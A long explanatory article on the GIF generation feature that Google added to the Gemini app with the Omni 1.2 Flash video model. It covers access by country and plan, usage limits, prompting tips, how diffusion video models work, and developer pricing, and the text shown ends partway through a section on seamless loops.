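# GIF generation in Google Gemini with the Omni 1.2 Flash model

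## What Google added to Gemini in November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Google added GIF generation to the Gemini app, its consumer AI assistant for the web and phones. A user describes a short animation in plain language, or uploads a photo or video to work from, and Gemini returns a silent, looping animation about three seconds long. The app uses Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, a video generation model that Google had released fifteen days earlier. The user can paste the result into a message, email or document, or save it as a .gif file.

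Google announced the feature in a short post on the social network X, which McNeal (2026) reproduced in full the same day in *Gemini can now be your go-to source for making GIFs*. Google told users to "Say goodbye to searching for the perfect one" and suggested making "looping photo effects" and "funny memes". It named Omni 1.2 Flash as its latest video model and promised "smooth motion and consistent quality across every frame". The post contains no measurements to support this marketing claim.

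Most of the other early facts came from reporters who had read Google's help pages. McNeal took the figure of about three seconds from Google's support documents. Jeles (2026), in *Google brings AI-generated GIFs to Gemini users*, a report for the Syrian news agency SANA, cited the same documents for the model's name. The fullest early account is *Forget searching for GIFs, Gemini can now make its own*, which the Jordanian site Ammon News reposted from the technology outlet Digital Trends. It covers the menus, the uploads and a set of ready-made templates for reaction memes. Jeles gives nearly all the same details, including the templates, so the two reports may well share an origin, and their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two clearly independent reports.

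The reporters disagree about who can use the feature. McNeal listed seven countries where it is available, while Ammon News and Jeles listed eight, and only for users who do not pay. None of the three describes trying the feature. The Digital Trends article ends by leaving open whether the results make good memes.

### A file format and a kind of message

GIF, short for Graphics Interchange Format, is an image file format that the American online service CompuServe introduced in 1987. A GIF file can hold a single picture or a series of pictures, called frames, but no sound. A phone or browser shows the frames one after another, fast enough to look like movement. At ten frames a second, a three-second animation needs thirty frames. The file can also include an instruction to start again after the last frame, which makes the animation loop.

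People call almost any short, silent, looping clip a GIF, and many messaging services send such clips as small video files because video compresses better. What matters to users is that the clip starts by itself in the conversation and lasts only a few seconds. McNeal uses the term in its strict sense when reporting that Gemini users can download a file "in .gif format", so the file should open in most programs that display pictures.

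The best-known use is the reaction GIF, a clip that someone sends in place of a written reply. It can show a facial expression or gesture that text conveys poorly. *You can now generate and edit GIFs with ChatGPT* (Carson, 2026), an Engadget article, gives the famous example of Homer Simpson backing slowly into a hedge until the leaves cover him. People send it when they want to disappear from an awkward exchange. Most recipients have seen it so often that it needs no caption, and some of them are tired of it.

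Making a GIF also saves the trouble of finding one. Ny Ando A. (2026), in *Plus besoin de chercher le GIF parfait, Gemini peut maintenant le créer*, a French report on the Gemini release, remarked that searching for the right GIF can take longer than the conversation it was meant for. Google's line about saying goodbye to searching addresses this complaint. A second motive is to appear in the GIF oneself. Oberoi (2026), in *ChatGPT finally adds the image tool the internet has been waiting for*, imagined people turning a photo of themselves into a private set of loops, one each for happiness, anger and surprise, and compared the result to Bitmoji, the cartoon avatars that people send as stickers. Oberoi was writing about OpenAI's rival tool, but Gemini also accepts photos, so it has the same appeal.

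### The app and the models behind it

"Gemini" is the name of both an app and a family of AI models, and reports on the GIF feature switch between the two meanings. A model is a trained system that turns an input into an output. In the app, a person types a prompt, such as "a cat in a raincoat shaking off water", and the app sends it to whichever model suits the job.

Gemini has made still pictures with an image model, which takes a prompt and returns a single picture. According to the April 2026 version of Google's help page *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps*, this model is Nano Banana 2, and paying subscribers can have a picture redone by the stronger Nano Banana Pro. An image model can also edit pictures. For example, a user can upload a portrait, ask for a different hairstyle, and get another still picture back.

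A video model generates a clip, which is harder than generating a still picture in one respect, because the frames have to be consistent with one another as well as look right individually. If the cat's raincoat is yellow with four buttons in the first frame, it should still be yellow with four buttons in the fortieth, after the cat has turned around and back. The phrase "consistent quality across every frame" in Google's announcement touches on this, though Google did not say what it meant by quality.

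Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Omni*, lists Omni beside Nano Banana, which is for detailed images, and Veo, which is for cinematic video with sound. Omni is more general. Google's launch post for the family, *Introducing Gemini Omni*, described a model that takes any combination of text, images, audio and video and produces video, with image and audio output to follow "in time". In the GIF model's name, Omni is the family, 1.2 is the version, and Flash is Google's label for its faster and cheaper models.

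The Gemini app could make short video clips well before November. According to Google's help page *Generate videos with Gemini Apps*, users could request a video with sound, then change the camera angle or remove an object with a further prompt. They could download the video or share it on YouTube. On 20 November, Google added GIFs, which are shorter, silent clips that loop and that people can drop into a chat.

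Google covers the feature in its help page on images, which McNeal links to for the three-second figure, although a video model makes the GIFs. The difference between image and video models hardly matters to someone using the app, but it does matter when comparing Gemini with OpenAI's ChatGPT, which makes GIFs with an image model, Images 2.6.

### Finding, converting and generating

Before tools like this, people had two main ways to get a GIF. The first was to search a large library by keyword, often from a button inside a messaging app. Oberoi names two such libraries, Giphy and Tenor. A search for "awkward" might bring up the clip of Homer Simpson backing into a hedge. Other people have already made the clips, and everyone who searches for the same word chooses from much the same ones.

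The second way was to convert part of an existing video. A person selects two or three seconds, say of a friend slipping on ice, and a program saves them as a GIF. Conversion may shrink the picture, drop frames and reduce the number of colours, but the GIF still shows the event that the camera recorded.

Generation differs from both because the model creates every frame from the prompt instead of using existing pictures. Repeating the prompt for the cat in the raincoat will usually produce a somewhat different cat.

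This division is less clear when users upload their own material. If a user uploads a photo of a dog and asks Gemini to make the dog shake its head, the model has to invent how the ears move and what the patch of sofa behind the head looks like, because the photo shows neither. The resulting GIF looks like a recording of a real dog but is mostly a guess. An uploaded video gives the model more information, but Ammon News and Jeles both describe uploaded photos and clips as references for a more personal result, which doesn't guarantee that the model will reproduce them. Neither report mentions an option to trim a clip and return it unaltered. Anyone who wants the exact moment when the friend fell on the ice is therefore better off with an ordinary converter, at least until Google says otherwise.

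Gemini very probably also converts video to GIF, because Omni outputs video and the user receives a .gif file. Google's announcement does not mention this step.

### From October to November 2026

The feature took about seven weeks to get from the first public trace to release, and a competitor's launch fell in between.

- **5 October.** The Japanese site Jetstream examined the files of that day's update to Google's Android app, version 17.64.13. As 石井 (2026), in *「Gemini」生成画像のGIFアニメーション化対応へ【アプリ解析】*, reported, they contained code for a button to turn a picture made in Gemini into an animated GIF. The button was not yet live.
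- **4 November.** OpenAI announced GIF creation in ChatGPT, as part of its new image model, in OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).
- **5 November.** Google released Omni 1.2 Flash. Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, Google's own post on the model, gave its selling points as clips of up to 15 seconds, stronger consistency and a price 30% lower.
- **20 November.** Google announced GIFs in the Gemini app.

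The last three dates come from the companies' own announcements. The first comes from one site's reading of an app's files, though Jetstream published the relevant lines, including the phrase "animate this image into a GIF". The code labels that phrase as a prompt, which suggests that tapping the button would send it to Gemini as if the user had typed it.

McNeal described Google as "playing a bit of catch-up" with OpenAI, which is fair going by release dates, since ChatGPT's GIFs came sixteen days earlier. But the October code shows that Google was preparing a GIF button a month before OpenAI announced anything, so OpenAI's launch is a poor explanation for where Google got the idea. The launch may still have hurried Google along, but neither company has published anything that confirms or rules this out. It is also unclear whether the October button and the November feature are the same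 piece of work. The button was for pictures that Gemini had already generated, while the released feature also starts from a prompt alone or from an upload, and the reports by McNeal, Ammon News and Jeles do not mention such a button.

Google has not explained why the GIFs arrived with Omni 1.2 Flash when the app already had an earlier Omni model. One plausible reason is the steadier frames that Nangia lists among the improvements, since any flaw in a three-second GIF repeats with every loop. Cost may also have been a factor. The 30% cut applies to the price Google charges for the model, but Google's own running costs probably fell too. That would matter for reaction GIFs, which people are likely to request far more casually than films.

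Access to the model also widened quickly. Oberoi (2026) reported in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* that on 5 November, using it in the Gemini app required a Google AI Ultra subscription, and people without one could try some of its abilities only in Flow and Google Vids. On 20 November, according to Ammon News, Google was offering GIFs made by the model to paying subscribers worldwide and to free users in a handful of countries.

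## Making a GIF in Gemini, and who can do it

Google explained how to start in a second post on X, which followed the announcement on 20 November and which Ny Ando A. reproduced. Together with the details that reporters added, it gives these steps:

1. Open Gemini on the web or a phone and sign in to a Google account.
2. Type a request in the main chat, or select the image tool or the video tool.
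3. Choose GIF in what Google calls the "format picker".
4. Describe the animation, and add a photo or video if there is one to work from.
5. Ask for changes in the same chat, then copy the result or download it as a .gif file.

Someone who starts in the main chat may be able to skip the third step, but Google's wording is unclear. Including "GIF" in the prompt is safest either way, because Gemini also makes still pictures and, for subscribers, ordinary videos.

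Google gave no waiting time for GIFs in either post. In the August 2026 version of its help page on videos, Google warned that a video may take a few minutes, during which the user can't continue the same chat but can start a new one. A silent three-second clip should take less time than a full video with sound.

Copying is the faster way to send the GIF, but Ammon News reported that pasting works in "supported apps", and some programs accept only a still picture from the clipboard. If the GIF arrives as a still picture, the sender can download the file and attach it instead.

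### Starting from text, a photo or a video

Someone who wants a GIF of a cat falling off a sofa can start from text alone, a photo or a video. The choice determines how much the model has to make up.

The prompt "a cat falls off a sofa" specifies an animal, a piece of furniture and an event, but not the cat's colour or age, the room, the camera position, or whether the cat rolls off in its sleep or misses a jump. It also doesn't specify a photographic look, so a cartoon would fit the prompt. A longer prompt can specify more of these details: "A fat ginger cat, asleep on the arm of a green sofa, rolls over and drops out of sight. Photorealistic, still camera, seen from the front."

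For still pictures, Google advised users in the April 2026 version of its image help page to name a style and describe the subject, its activity and its surroundings. In a GIF, the activity needs the most care because three seconds is enough for about one event. A cat that wakes, stretches, walks along the backrest and falls is probably too much. Users who can't decide on the wording can work it out with Gemini in the main chat before generating anything, as Google suggests for videos.

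A photo supplies details that are hard to describe in words. If a user uploads a picture of their cat asleep on the sofa, it already shows the markings on the cat's face and the scratched armrest, so the prompt only has to describe the movement, such as a fall. The model still has to invent the fall and the cat's belly, and the owner, who knows what the belly looks like, is more likely than a stranger to notice if it looks wrong.

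Adding more pictures gives Gemini more detail to work from. According to Ny Ando A., it accepts up to five images and one video as references, so the owner could add a photo of the cat lying on its back. The owner could also ask for things that weren't in the photo, such as a cliff edge under the sofa. *Gemini теперь создает GIF-анимации по текстовому запросу* (Козачинский, 2026), a report for the Ukrainian outlet Focus, describes an example from Google in which a woman gives herself laser eyes.

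A video adds the movement. A phone clip of the real accident shows the cat twisting, hanging on by its claws for a second, and disappearing, so the prompt can focus on changes, such as adding a small parachute. Gemini may not keep the original timing, since it uses the upload only as a reference. Part of any clip longer than three seconds also has to be left out, so it is sensible to trim the clip to the fall before uploading it.

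The limit of five images and one video also suggests that users can combine the two. For example, a user could upload a friend's clip of a falling cat with photos of their own cat, and ask Gemini to replace the cat in the clip with theirs. The reports do not describe anyone trying this. Users need the right to use whatever they upload, and it is easier to get permission for a friend's clip than for one from the internet.

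### Where video uploads are unavailable

Users can make a GIF from their own photo, but can upload a video to start from only "in supported regions", according to *Gemini pozazdrościło ChatGPT. Dostajemy nową, przydatną funkcję* (Banasiak, 2026), a report for the Polish site Instalki based on Google's help page. Banasiak didn't list these regions.

Google had already published such a list for Omni's ordinary videos. In August, it excluded users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland, the UK and some US states from uploading videos for editing. The simplest reading of Banasiak's phrase is that the same restriction applies to GIFs, although Google wrote this before GIFs existed in the app, and using a clip as a loose reference is arguably different from editing it.

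If so, people in France, Germany and the UK can make GIFs only from text and photos. They can still upload a single frame from their clip. The GIF would then show the right cat on the right sofa, but the model would have to make up the fall.

### Templates and revisions

Users who don't want to write a full description can pick a reaction meme template and, as Ny Ando A. described, adapt it with their own request. Google said in its August page on videos that templates let users apply a curated style with a single tap, and the GIF templates probably work similarly.

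Templates suit standard reactions, such as a shrug or a round of applause, better than private jokes, because it matters little if other people use the same design. Writing a short prompt for the cat falling off the sofa would likely be quicker than searching for a similar template, and Google promised to end that kind of searching.

After the first result, the user can ask for changes in ordinary language. For example, if the GIF shows a cat landing on its feet, the user can write "make it land on its back", and then "remove the lamp". Banasiak listed objects, characters and the look of the scene as things users can change. For Omni's videos, Google also let users add a new reference picture with each request.

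Changing the cat's landing requires the model to produce new frames, so other details may also change. It's safer to download a nearly perfect GIF before asking for an edit.

### Which countries, and with or without a plan

Google's second post also has the clearest statement on access. Google wrote that GIFs were "available to all Google AI subscribers and free of charge in" the US, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, the UK, Germany and France. Google AI subscribers pay for a Plus, Pro or Ultra plan. Ammon News and Ny Ando A. both took the sentence to mean that subscribers have the feature everywhere and other people have it in the eight countries.

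That is the natural reading, mainly because of the word "all". But the sentence could also mean that the list of countries applies to both groups, so a subscriber anywhere else has no access. Banasiak gave an even stricter account on 21 November, telling Polish readers that the feature worked in eight countries, not including Poland, and that users also needed a subscription.

Banasiak relied on Google's help page. Ammon News partly confirmed this account a day later, reporting that the page still listed a Google AI plan as a requirement even though Google had announced free access. Google's post and help page therefore contradicted each other for at least two days. The post is the better guide, because Google is unlikely to have written "free of charge" and named eight countries by accident, while the line about a paid plan could easily be left over from an older text. That line may have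 come from the rules for ordinary Omni videos, which do require a subscription.

The disagreement about France has a different cause. Two days after McNeal, Козачинский gave the same list of seven countries, without France, but this adds little evidence because Козачинский took the news from another site, SammyFans.

France was on Google's list almost from the start, nearly four hours before McNeal's article appeared. Posts on X have ID numbers that encode the time of publication, and those of Google's two posts are about 25 seconds apart. McNeal relied on the support documents for other details, so most likely the article omitted France because an early version of the help page did. Banasiak, who cited the same page the next morning, listed all eight countries.

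Google is also releasing the feature gradually, according to Ammon News, Ny Ando A. and Banasiak, so someone who meets every condition may still find no GIF option in the format picker. A missing option is therefore weak evidence about who is eligible, and a reporter who checks one account on one day can't tell a regional block from a delay.

### Quotas, prices and ages

Google does not publish a fixed daily limit for GIFs. Its current plan comparison table has rows for video and music but none for GIFs. GIFs presumably count towards the Gemini app's general usage limit.

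In April 2026, Google still set that limit as a fixed daily number, such as 20 images without a plan and up to 1,000 with Ultra. Older guides may still list these figures. On 17 May, Google replaced them with a limit based on computing power. Each request now uses part of an allowance, and the amount depends on how complex the prompt is, which features it uses and how long the chat has become. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly maximum. Images, videos and music use it up faster than text.

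Google states the allowance only as a multiple of what a user without a plan gets. The prices below are for the US in early December 2026, and the multiples for Ultra are calculated from Google's statement that Ultra offers 5 or 20 times the Pro limit.

| Plan | Price per month | Usage limit, compared with no plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | 1× |
| Plus | $4.99 | 2× |
| Pro | $19.99 | 4× |
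| Ultra 5x | $99.99 | 20× |
| Ultra 20x | $199.99 | 80× |

Plus is the obvious first step for someone who only wants more GIFs. It doubles the allowance for about five dollars, and doubling it again costs another fifteen. Users can also buy AI credits to continue past their limit.

The allowance may cover about fifteen three-second GIFs on the Pro plan, and three or four without a plan, before the user has to wait. This is a rough guess based on the best available evidence, a June test of an earlier Omni model in *Gemini Omni: AI Video Generation Inside Gemini* (Analytics Vidhya, 2026). One ten-second video used about 22% of the tester's limit, apparently on the Pro plan, so a three-second GIF would use between 6% and 7% if usage rises in proportion to length. The real number of GIFs could be well above or below this estimate, because the test used a different version of the model and some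 of the usage per request may be the same however short the clip is.

Every correction to the cat's landing is another request, and because the length of the chat counts toward the usage limit, the tenth correction may use more of it than the first. A user who has moved far from the original idea may do better to open a new chat and write one complete prompt.

The feature is very probably for adults only, because GIFs combine the image page's rules with the video model. In April, Google barred users under 18, or the applicable age in their country, from generating images with a personal account, and it sets the same minimum of 18 for Omni's videos. Google's current terms also limit the plans to adults, although in April Google still let people aged 13 and over use Gemini with a plan in most countries outside Europe. Work and school accounts can have different rules.

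### A free user in France and a subscriber in Italy

According to Google's post, an adult in Lyon with an ordinary Google account and no paid plan can make GIFs for free. Two of the reports contradict this by leaving France out, and Banasiak's does so by listing a subscription as a requirement, but all three are weaker evidence than a direct statement from Google. The user in Lyon should therefore expect to find GIF in the format picker, though perhaps not immediately. Uploading a video of the cat will probably not work, and a handful of attempts may use up the allowance for the next few hours.

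It is less clear whether a Plus subscriber in Bologna has access. Italy is on none of the lists, so the answer depends on whether "all Google AI subscribers" is meant literally. Google does sell its plans in Italy, according to its April list of countries. On the natural reading of the post, the subscriber has access.

However, Busi (2026), in *Dopo ChatGPT, anche Gemini ora permette di creare GIF*, reported on the Italian site Telefonino on 23 November that GIFs were not yet available in Italy. For people without a plan, this is correct on any reading of Google's post. For subscribers, it conflicts with the natural reading, unless the gradual release hadn't reached Italy by then. Banasiak's account of Poland supports Busi's, since the two countries are in the same position. But Banasiak also relied on the help page that contradicted Google's post about free access, so that account is a poor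 basis for deciding the question.

The subscriber in Bologna probably has the feature or will get it soon, though this is much less certain than the case in Lyon. Someone who already pays can check at no extra cost. Someone in Italy without a plan would be unwise to buy one just for the GIFs before hearing from a subscriber there who has the feature, because Google gives no refunds for part of a billing period unless the law requires it.

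## The video model behind the feature

Google named one model, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, for all of the app's GIFs, for both free and paying users. It belongs to a family of models that generate video from text, images, audio and video. The Hindi edition of Google's developer guide to version 1.1 lists processing these inputs together among the features that distinguish Omni from earlier video models.

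Suppose someone uploads a photo of their cat and a clip of another cat falling off a sofa, and writes "make my cat fall like this". "My cat" refers to the photo and "like this" to the clip, so the model has to relate all three inputs. The guide has a similar example, a prompt for realistic footage based on a drawing of a fish leaping out of the water. The prompt specifies that the drawing is only a reference for the movement and should never appear in the footage. Without such an instruction, the model infers how to use the picture from the rest of the prompt. People making GIFs can probably avoid some surprises by writing what a photo is for, such as "use this cat, but not this room".

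Google's model card for the first version lists audio as an input, but Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview*, a page for business developers, lists it as unsupported. Support seems to depend on the product and version, though this hardly matters for GIFs, which are silent.

The developer guide also contains a sample response, with a text step labelled "thought" between the user's prompt and the finished video. Omni seems to write some kind of plan before making the video, as many chat models do before answering. The sample has only a placeholder where the plan would be.

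### From Omni Flash to Omni 1.2 Flash

Google released the first version, Omni Flash, on 19 May 2026. Plus, Pro and Ultra subscribers worldwide could use it in the Gemini app and in Flow, Google's AI filmmaking tool, and everyone could use it for free in YouTube Shorts and the YouTube Create app.

Omni appears to have taken over from Veo as Google's main video model. In Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the technical summaries the company publishes with its models, the newest Veo entry dates from April 2026, a month before Omni's release. The index lists Omni in the Gemini section with the chat models, and Veo in a separate section for image, music and video generators.

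Version 1.1 followed on 27 August. *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* (Nangia and Fortin, 2026) presented it to developers as a set of new creative controls. *Google releases Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash with 4K video output* (van Weelie, 2026) listed the main ones. Scene extension continues an existing clip. Interpolation, which could be useful for loops, generates the movement between a first and last picture supplied by the user. Developers could also generate cheap, low-resolution drafts at 360p or output video at up to 4K.

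The drafts are for trying out ideas. They are up to 60% faster than standard 720p video and a third of the cost, according to Google figures repeated by Atlas Cloud, a company that sells access to AI models. The 1080p and 4K versions are enlargements, according to Google's developer guide, so their extra pixels may not add real detail. Google DeepMind's product page also describes using up to three seconds of video as a reference for a new scene.

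Google released version 1.2 on 5 November. It raised the maximum clip length from 10 seconds to 15, and Oberoi reported that users can choose any whole number of seconds from three upwards. The Chinese site DoNews has the fullest account of the other changes (杨, 2026). Users can edit a full 15-second clip over several turns without regenerating all of it, for example by replacing the background, then changing the weather, then switching from landscape to portrait. Google also promised clearer lip movements and steadier camera work.

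According to a listing in the software directory TrustList (2026), compiled from Google's developer pages, each turn can lengthen a clip by 3 to 10 seconds, up to a total of 30, and up to six reference images can be used to keep a character consistent. Ny Ando A. put the limit for GIFs at five images and one video, which is also six uploads, though this may be a coincidence.

For someone making a GIF, the main improvement is the steadier picture. Oberoi quoted Google as promising "less visual drift or morphing across motion and camera transitions". GIFs have no sound, so the better speech doesn't help, and the extra five seconds make no difference to a three-second clip.

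Three seconds is the shortest clip that Omni makes. Google's specification page for developers, *Gemini Omni Flash*, lists the same minimum for version 1.1. Google has not explained the length of its GIFs, but the simplest explanation is that the app requests the shortest clip available. Many reactions are shorter. A blink or a raised eyebrow lasts well under a second, so the model has to fill the rest of the clip, and a user who wants only the blink has to trim the file in another program.

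The three-second limit on reference videos may also affect GIFs. If the app treats an uploaded clip as a reference, as Ammon News and Jeles describe, only three seconds of it can guide the result.

### How a prompt becomes a clip

Google has published little about how Omni works. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), the model card of 19 May, describes Omni as a transformer, the type of neural network that most chatbots also use. Google trained it on text, images, audio and video. The audio and video had written captions at different levels of detail, which is probably one reason Omni can work from a short prompt such as "a cat falls off a sofa" or from a full paragraph. Google also filtered the training videos for safety and quality and removed near-duplicates. The card doesn't explain how the model produces frames. Google DeepMind has since issued a separate card for 1.2, so some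 details may differ for the model that makes GIFs.

Most current video models use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a clip remains. Google has described Veo 3 as a diffusion model. Omni may well be one too, but the word "transformer" doesn't confirm this, because developers use transformers both for diffusion and for generating output piece by piece, as chatbots do with text. The rest of this explanation covers diffusion video models in general, and its figures are typical of those models, not specific to Omni.

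A three-second 720p clip at 24 frames a second has 72 frames of 921,600 pixels each, or about 66 million pixels. To make this manageable, developers train a separate network, an autoencoder, to compress video into a much smaller grid of numbers and expand the grid into video again. The video model works only on this grid. A typical autoencoder shrinks the width and height by a factor of eight and the number of frames by four, so the clip becomes 18 time slices of 160 by 90 cells, or about 259,000 cells, each containing a short list of numbers.

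In training, the developers take the grid of a real clip and mix it with random noise:

mixture = (1 − t) × clip + t × noise

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean clip, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The model receives the mixture, the value of t and the clip's caption, and has to predict the difference between the noise and the clip:

direction = noise − clip

Suppose one number in the grid is 0.8 in the clip and −0.4 in the noise. Halfway, at t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.2. The correct direction is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. The training program compares the model's prediction with this answer, adjusts the model slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with a very large number of clips and noise levels.

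To make a new clip, the program starts at t = 1 with a grid of pure noise and no clip behind it. The model predicts a direction, and the program moves a small step the opposite way:

new mixture = old mixture − step size × direction

With the numbers above, one step of 0.5 from the halfway point gives 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, the original value. A single step from pure noise, however, would give a blur, because countless different clips fit the prompt "a cat falls off a sofa" and the model's best first prediction is roughly an average of them. After a small step, the mixture is slightly closer to some of these clips than to others, so the next prediction can be more specific. The position of the sofa and the rough path of the cat usually emerge early, while the fur and the weave of the cushions emerge late. A program might take fifty steps, but developers often train faster models to need far fewer.

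The prompt enters at every step. A text encoder turns it into numbers, and the transformer's attention mechanism lets each part of the grid draw on the words that matter to it. Many systems then strengthen the effect by making each prediction twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerating the difference:

direction = without prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

At w = 1 this is just the prediction with the prompt. Higher values make the clip follow the prompt more closely, but if w is too high, the colours become garish and the results less varied. A photo can guide the process in much the same way. The program compresses it into a separate grid, which the model receives as an extra input at each step.

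When the noise is gone, the autoencoder expands the grid into 72 frames. The same prompt with different starting noise produces a different clip, so asking again gives a somewhat different cat. Developers receive Omni's output as an MP4 and have to convert it if they want a GIF.

### Why it is hard to keep a cat the same

A film studio that animates a cat by computer builds one three-dimensional model and moves it around, so a white left forepaw stays white in every frame. A diffusion model has no three-dimensional model of the cat. It has to generate the paw correctly, as a pattern of numbers, in each of the 18 time slices, and only the attention mechanism keeps the slices consistent.

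Attention across a whole clip takes a lot of computing. If the model handles the grid in blocks of two by two cells, a three-second clip has 64,800 blocks, and comparing every block with every other one takes about 4.2 billion comparisons. A 15-second clip has five times as many blocks and needs 25 times as many comparisons. Developers can reduce the computing by comparing each block mostly with its neighbours, but this weakens the link between distant frames. For that reason alone, a three-second clip should be easier to keep steady than a 15-second one.

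Objects that disappear and return are a particular problem. When the cat rolls behind the arm of the sofa and comes out on the other side, the model has to recover the color of its white paw from frames before the paw was hidden. A ginger paw would look natural in any single frame, so a viewer would notice the mistake only by remembering the start of the clip.

The model also can't keep everything the same, because a video is supposed to change. The cat's outline should change as it twists, and its fur should darken in the shadow of the sofa, but it should still have four legs. Consistency is hard to measure for the same reason. A common automatic test compares the subject's appearance from frame to frame, which gives a perfect score to a frozen picture that would be useless as a video. Good benchmarks therefore also measure how much movement there is.

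Fast movement is hard to get right because it spans so few frames. A cat that drops 60 centimetres from the arm of a sofa reaches the floor in about 0.35 seconds, or eight frames. After typical compression, the model has only two time slices to represent the whole fall. Slow movements such as a nod or a shrug should come out better.

Errors can also accumulate in longer videos. To extend a clip, the model continues from frames it generated, so an animal's fifth leg in the last second of the old clip may persist throughout the new one. A single three-second GIF avoids this problem, but a series of edits to one GIF may not, because each edit starts from the previous result.

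### Known weaknesses and missing tests

In the May model card, Google DeepMind said Omni Flash was still unreliable at keeping everything consistent throughout edits, generating complex motion, and rendering text accurately. All three affect GIFs, because people often refine a GIF over several requests, a clip of something like a falling cat involves complex motion, and many memes have a caption. Google set out to fix the consistency problem in version 1.2. According to 杨, it also promised that the lettering on a product's packaging would stay the same from different camera angles. That should help with text in an uploaded picture but doesn't guarantee that the model can spell a new caption. For a caption with more than a few words, it may be safer to generate the GIF without text and add the words in another program.

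Google DeepMind presents Omni's text rendering much more favorably on its product page than in the model card. One example shows an object for every letter of the alphabet, each with a handwritten label and on screen for about nine frames. The model has to render 26 labels correctly in 234 frames, or just under ten seconds. The request is ambitious, but the company chose the example, and one success doesn't show how often the model fails. The model card is more trustworthy here because a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product.

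There is very little independent evidence about Omni 1.2 Flash. TrustList looked for a test when it compiled its listing and found none. So all the claims about steadier characters and objects come from Google, directly or through reporters, and none includes a measurement of the improvement.

The most likely source of an outside comparison is Arena, a website where people vote between the outputs of two AI models without knowing which model made each one. The site converts the votes into Elo scores, a type of rating from chess. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of Arena's rankings for 9 to 15 November, put two versions of ByteDance's Seedance sixth and seventh for video, and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 eighth. Its overview of the video ranking covers only Chinese models and gives no position for Omni 1.2.

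That week would have been early for a reliable score anyway, because Omni 1.2 was only four days old when the week began. IT之家 noted that a new model needs a certain number of votes before it enters a ranking, and that scores within the margin of error count as a tie. More votes narrow that margin. In the same week's ranking of chat models, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,273 votes and a margin of 10 points either way, while Gemini 4 Argon had 20,779 votes and a margin of 5. Carbon was four points ahead, which corresponds to beating Argon about 50.6% of the time.

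A high ranking for Omni 1.2 would be only indirect evidence of how well it makes GIFs, because people who vote on videos may reward elaborate camera movement, which is of little use in a thumb-sized reaction GIF. A more useful test would run the same fifty short prompts more than once on several models and have people count the clips in which a face changes or an extra limb appears. They would need to check the finished GIFs, since converting a clip can add flaws.

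### The developer price of three seconds

Google doesn't charge per GIF in the Gemini app, but it charges developers who use Omni in their own products. It bills them by the token, a unit of data, and counts 5,792 tokens for each second of 720p video. Version 1.1 cost $17.50 per million tokens, or about $0.10 per second. TrustList lists version 1.2 at $12 per million, which is 31% lower and agrees with the $0.07 per second that 杨 reported.

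A three-second clip uses 3 × 5,792 = 17,376 tokens. At $12 per million tokens, it costs about 21 cents, down from 30 cents before the price cut. The table uses TrustList's prices for each resolution.

| Resolution | Per second | 3 seconds | 15 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 360p | $0.023 | $0.07 | $0.35 |
| 720p | $0.07 | $0.21 | $1.04 |
| 1080p (enlarged) | $0.104 | $0.31 | $1.56 |
| 4K (enlarged) | $0.209 | $0.63 | $3.14 |

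These prices cover only the finished video. Developers pay a little more for the prompt and any uploads, and they pay again for each new attempt. Atlas Cloud warned that people tend to leave repeat attempts out of their estimates. Four attempts to get the cat's landing right use about 83 cents' worth of video at 720p.

Generating the 72 frames as separate pictures would cost $2.42, more than eleven times as much as the video, and the cat would probably look different in many of them. That total is based on the $0.0336 Google charges developers for a picture of about one megapixel from its image model Nano Banana 2.1.

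Google has not announced which resolution the app uses for GIFs. A small GIF doesn't need 720p, so the app could plausibly use 360p, which costs developers 7 cents a clip. At developer prices, a Plus subscriber's monthly $4.99 would buy about 24 three-second clips at 720p, or 72 at 360p. Google's own costs are presumably lower, but GIFs are still expensive to give away compared with text, which helps to explain why the app limits how many GIFs people can make.

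### Who can make longer videos with Omni 1.2

Google restricted access to full-length videos much more tightly. At first, only Ultra subscribers could make them in the Gemini app, and 杨 reported that even they would get access gradually. By contrast, Google had offered the first Omni model in the app to Plus, Pro and Ultra subscribers in May. Version 1.1 had also been open to all three groups in Flow, according to Dawan Africa's *Google launches new AI model for developers and content creators* (2026). Oberoi thought it plausible that Plus and Pro subscribers would get 1.2 later, but had no date.

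Cost is a likely reason Google restricted full-length videos more than GIFs. At developer prices, a three-second clip costs a fifth as much as a 15-second one at the same resolution, and a GIF doesn't need the high resolution that people expect of a video.

Outside the Gemini app, the rules for 1.2 were looser from the start. Google Vids, a video editor meant mainly for work, offered 15-second clips at no additional cost. In Flow, people without a paid plan could direct scenes and edit them over several turns. Oberoi could not establish whether Flow gave them all of the model's abilities, or whether Vids included the other improvements. Developers, however, had to pay for any use, because the API has no free tier for Omni.

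Someone without a plan who finds three seconds too short can therefore generate a longer clip in Vids, cut it to length, and turn it into a GIF with an ordinary converter. This takes more work than asking Gemini for a GIF, but it leaves enough time for the cat to wake up, stretch and walk along the sofa before it falls.

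## From a three-second clip to a looping GIF file

To turn a clip made in Vids into a looping GIF, a user has to make the end of the clip lead back to the beginning and fit the frames into a file format from the 1980s. Gemini does both without showing the steps, and Google has not explained them. But the usual methods are well known, and each leaves traces in the finished GIF.

### When a loop is seamless

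A loop is seamless if viewers can't see where the GIF restarts. This requires the change from the last frame to the first to look like the change between any other two neighbouring frames.

A three-second clip at ten frames a second has 30 frames. If it shows a wheel with one red spoke turning at 120 degrees per second, the spoke moves 12 degrees per frame and completes exactly one turn. The spoke starts at 0 degrees and reaches 348 in the last frame, so returning to the first frame moves it another 12 degrees and the join is invisible. At 100 degrees per second, the spoke moves 10 degrees per frame and reaches only 290 in the last frame. Returning to the first frame then moves it 70 degrees instead of 10, so the wheel jumps every time the GIF restarts.

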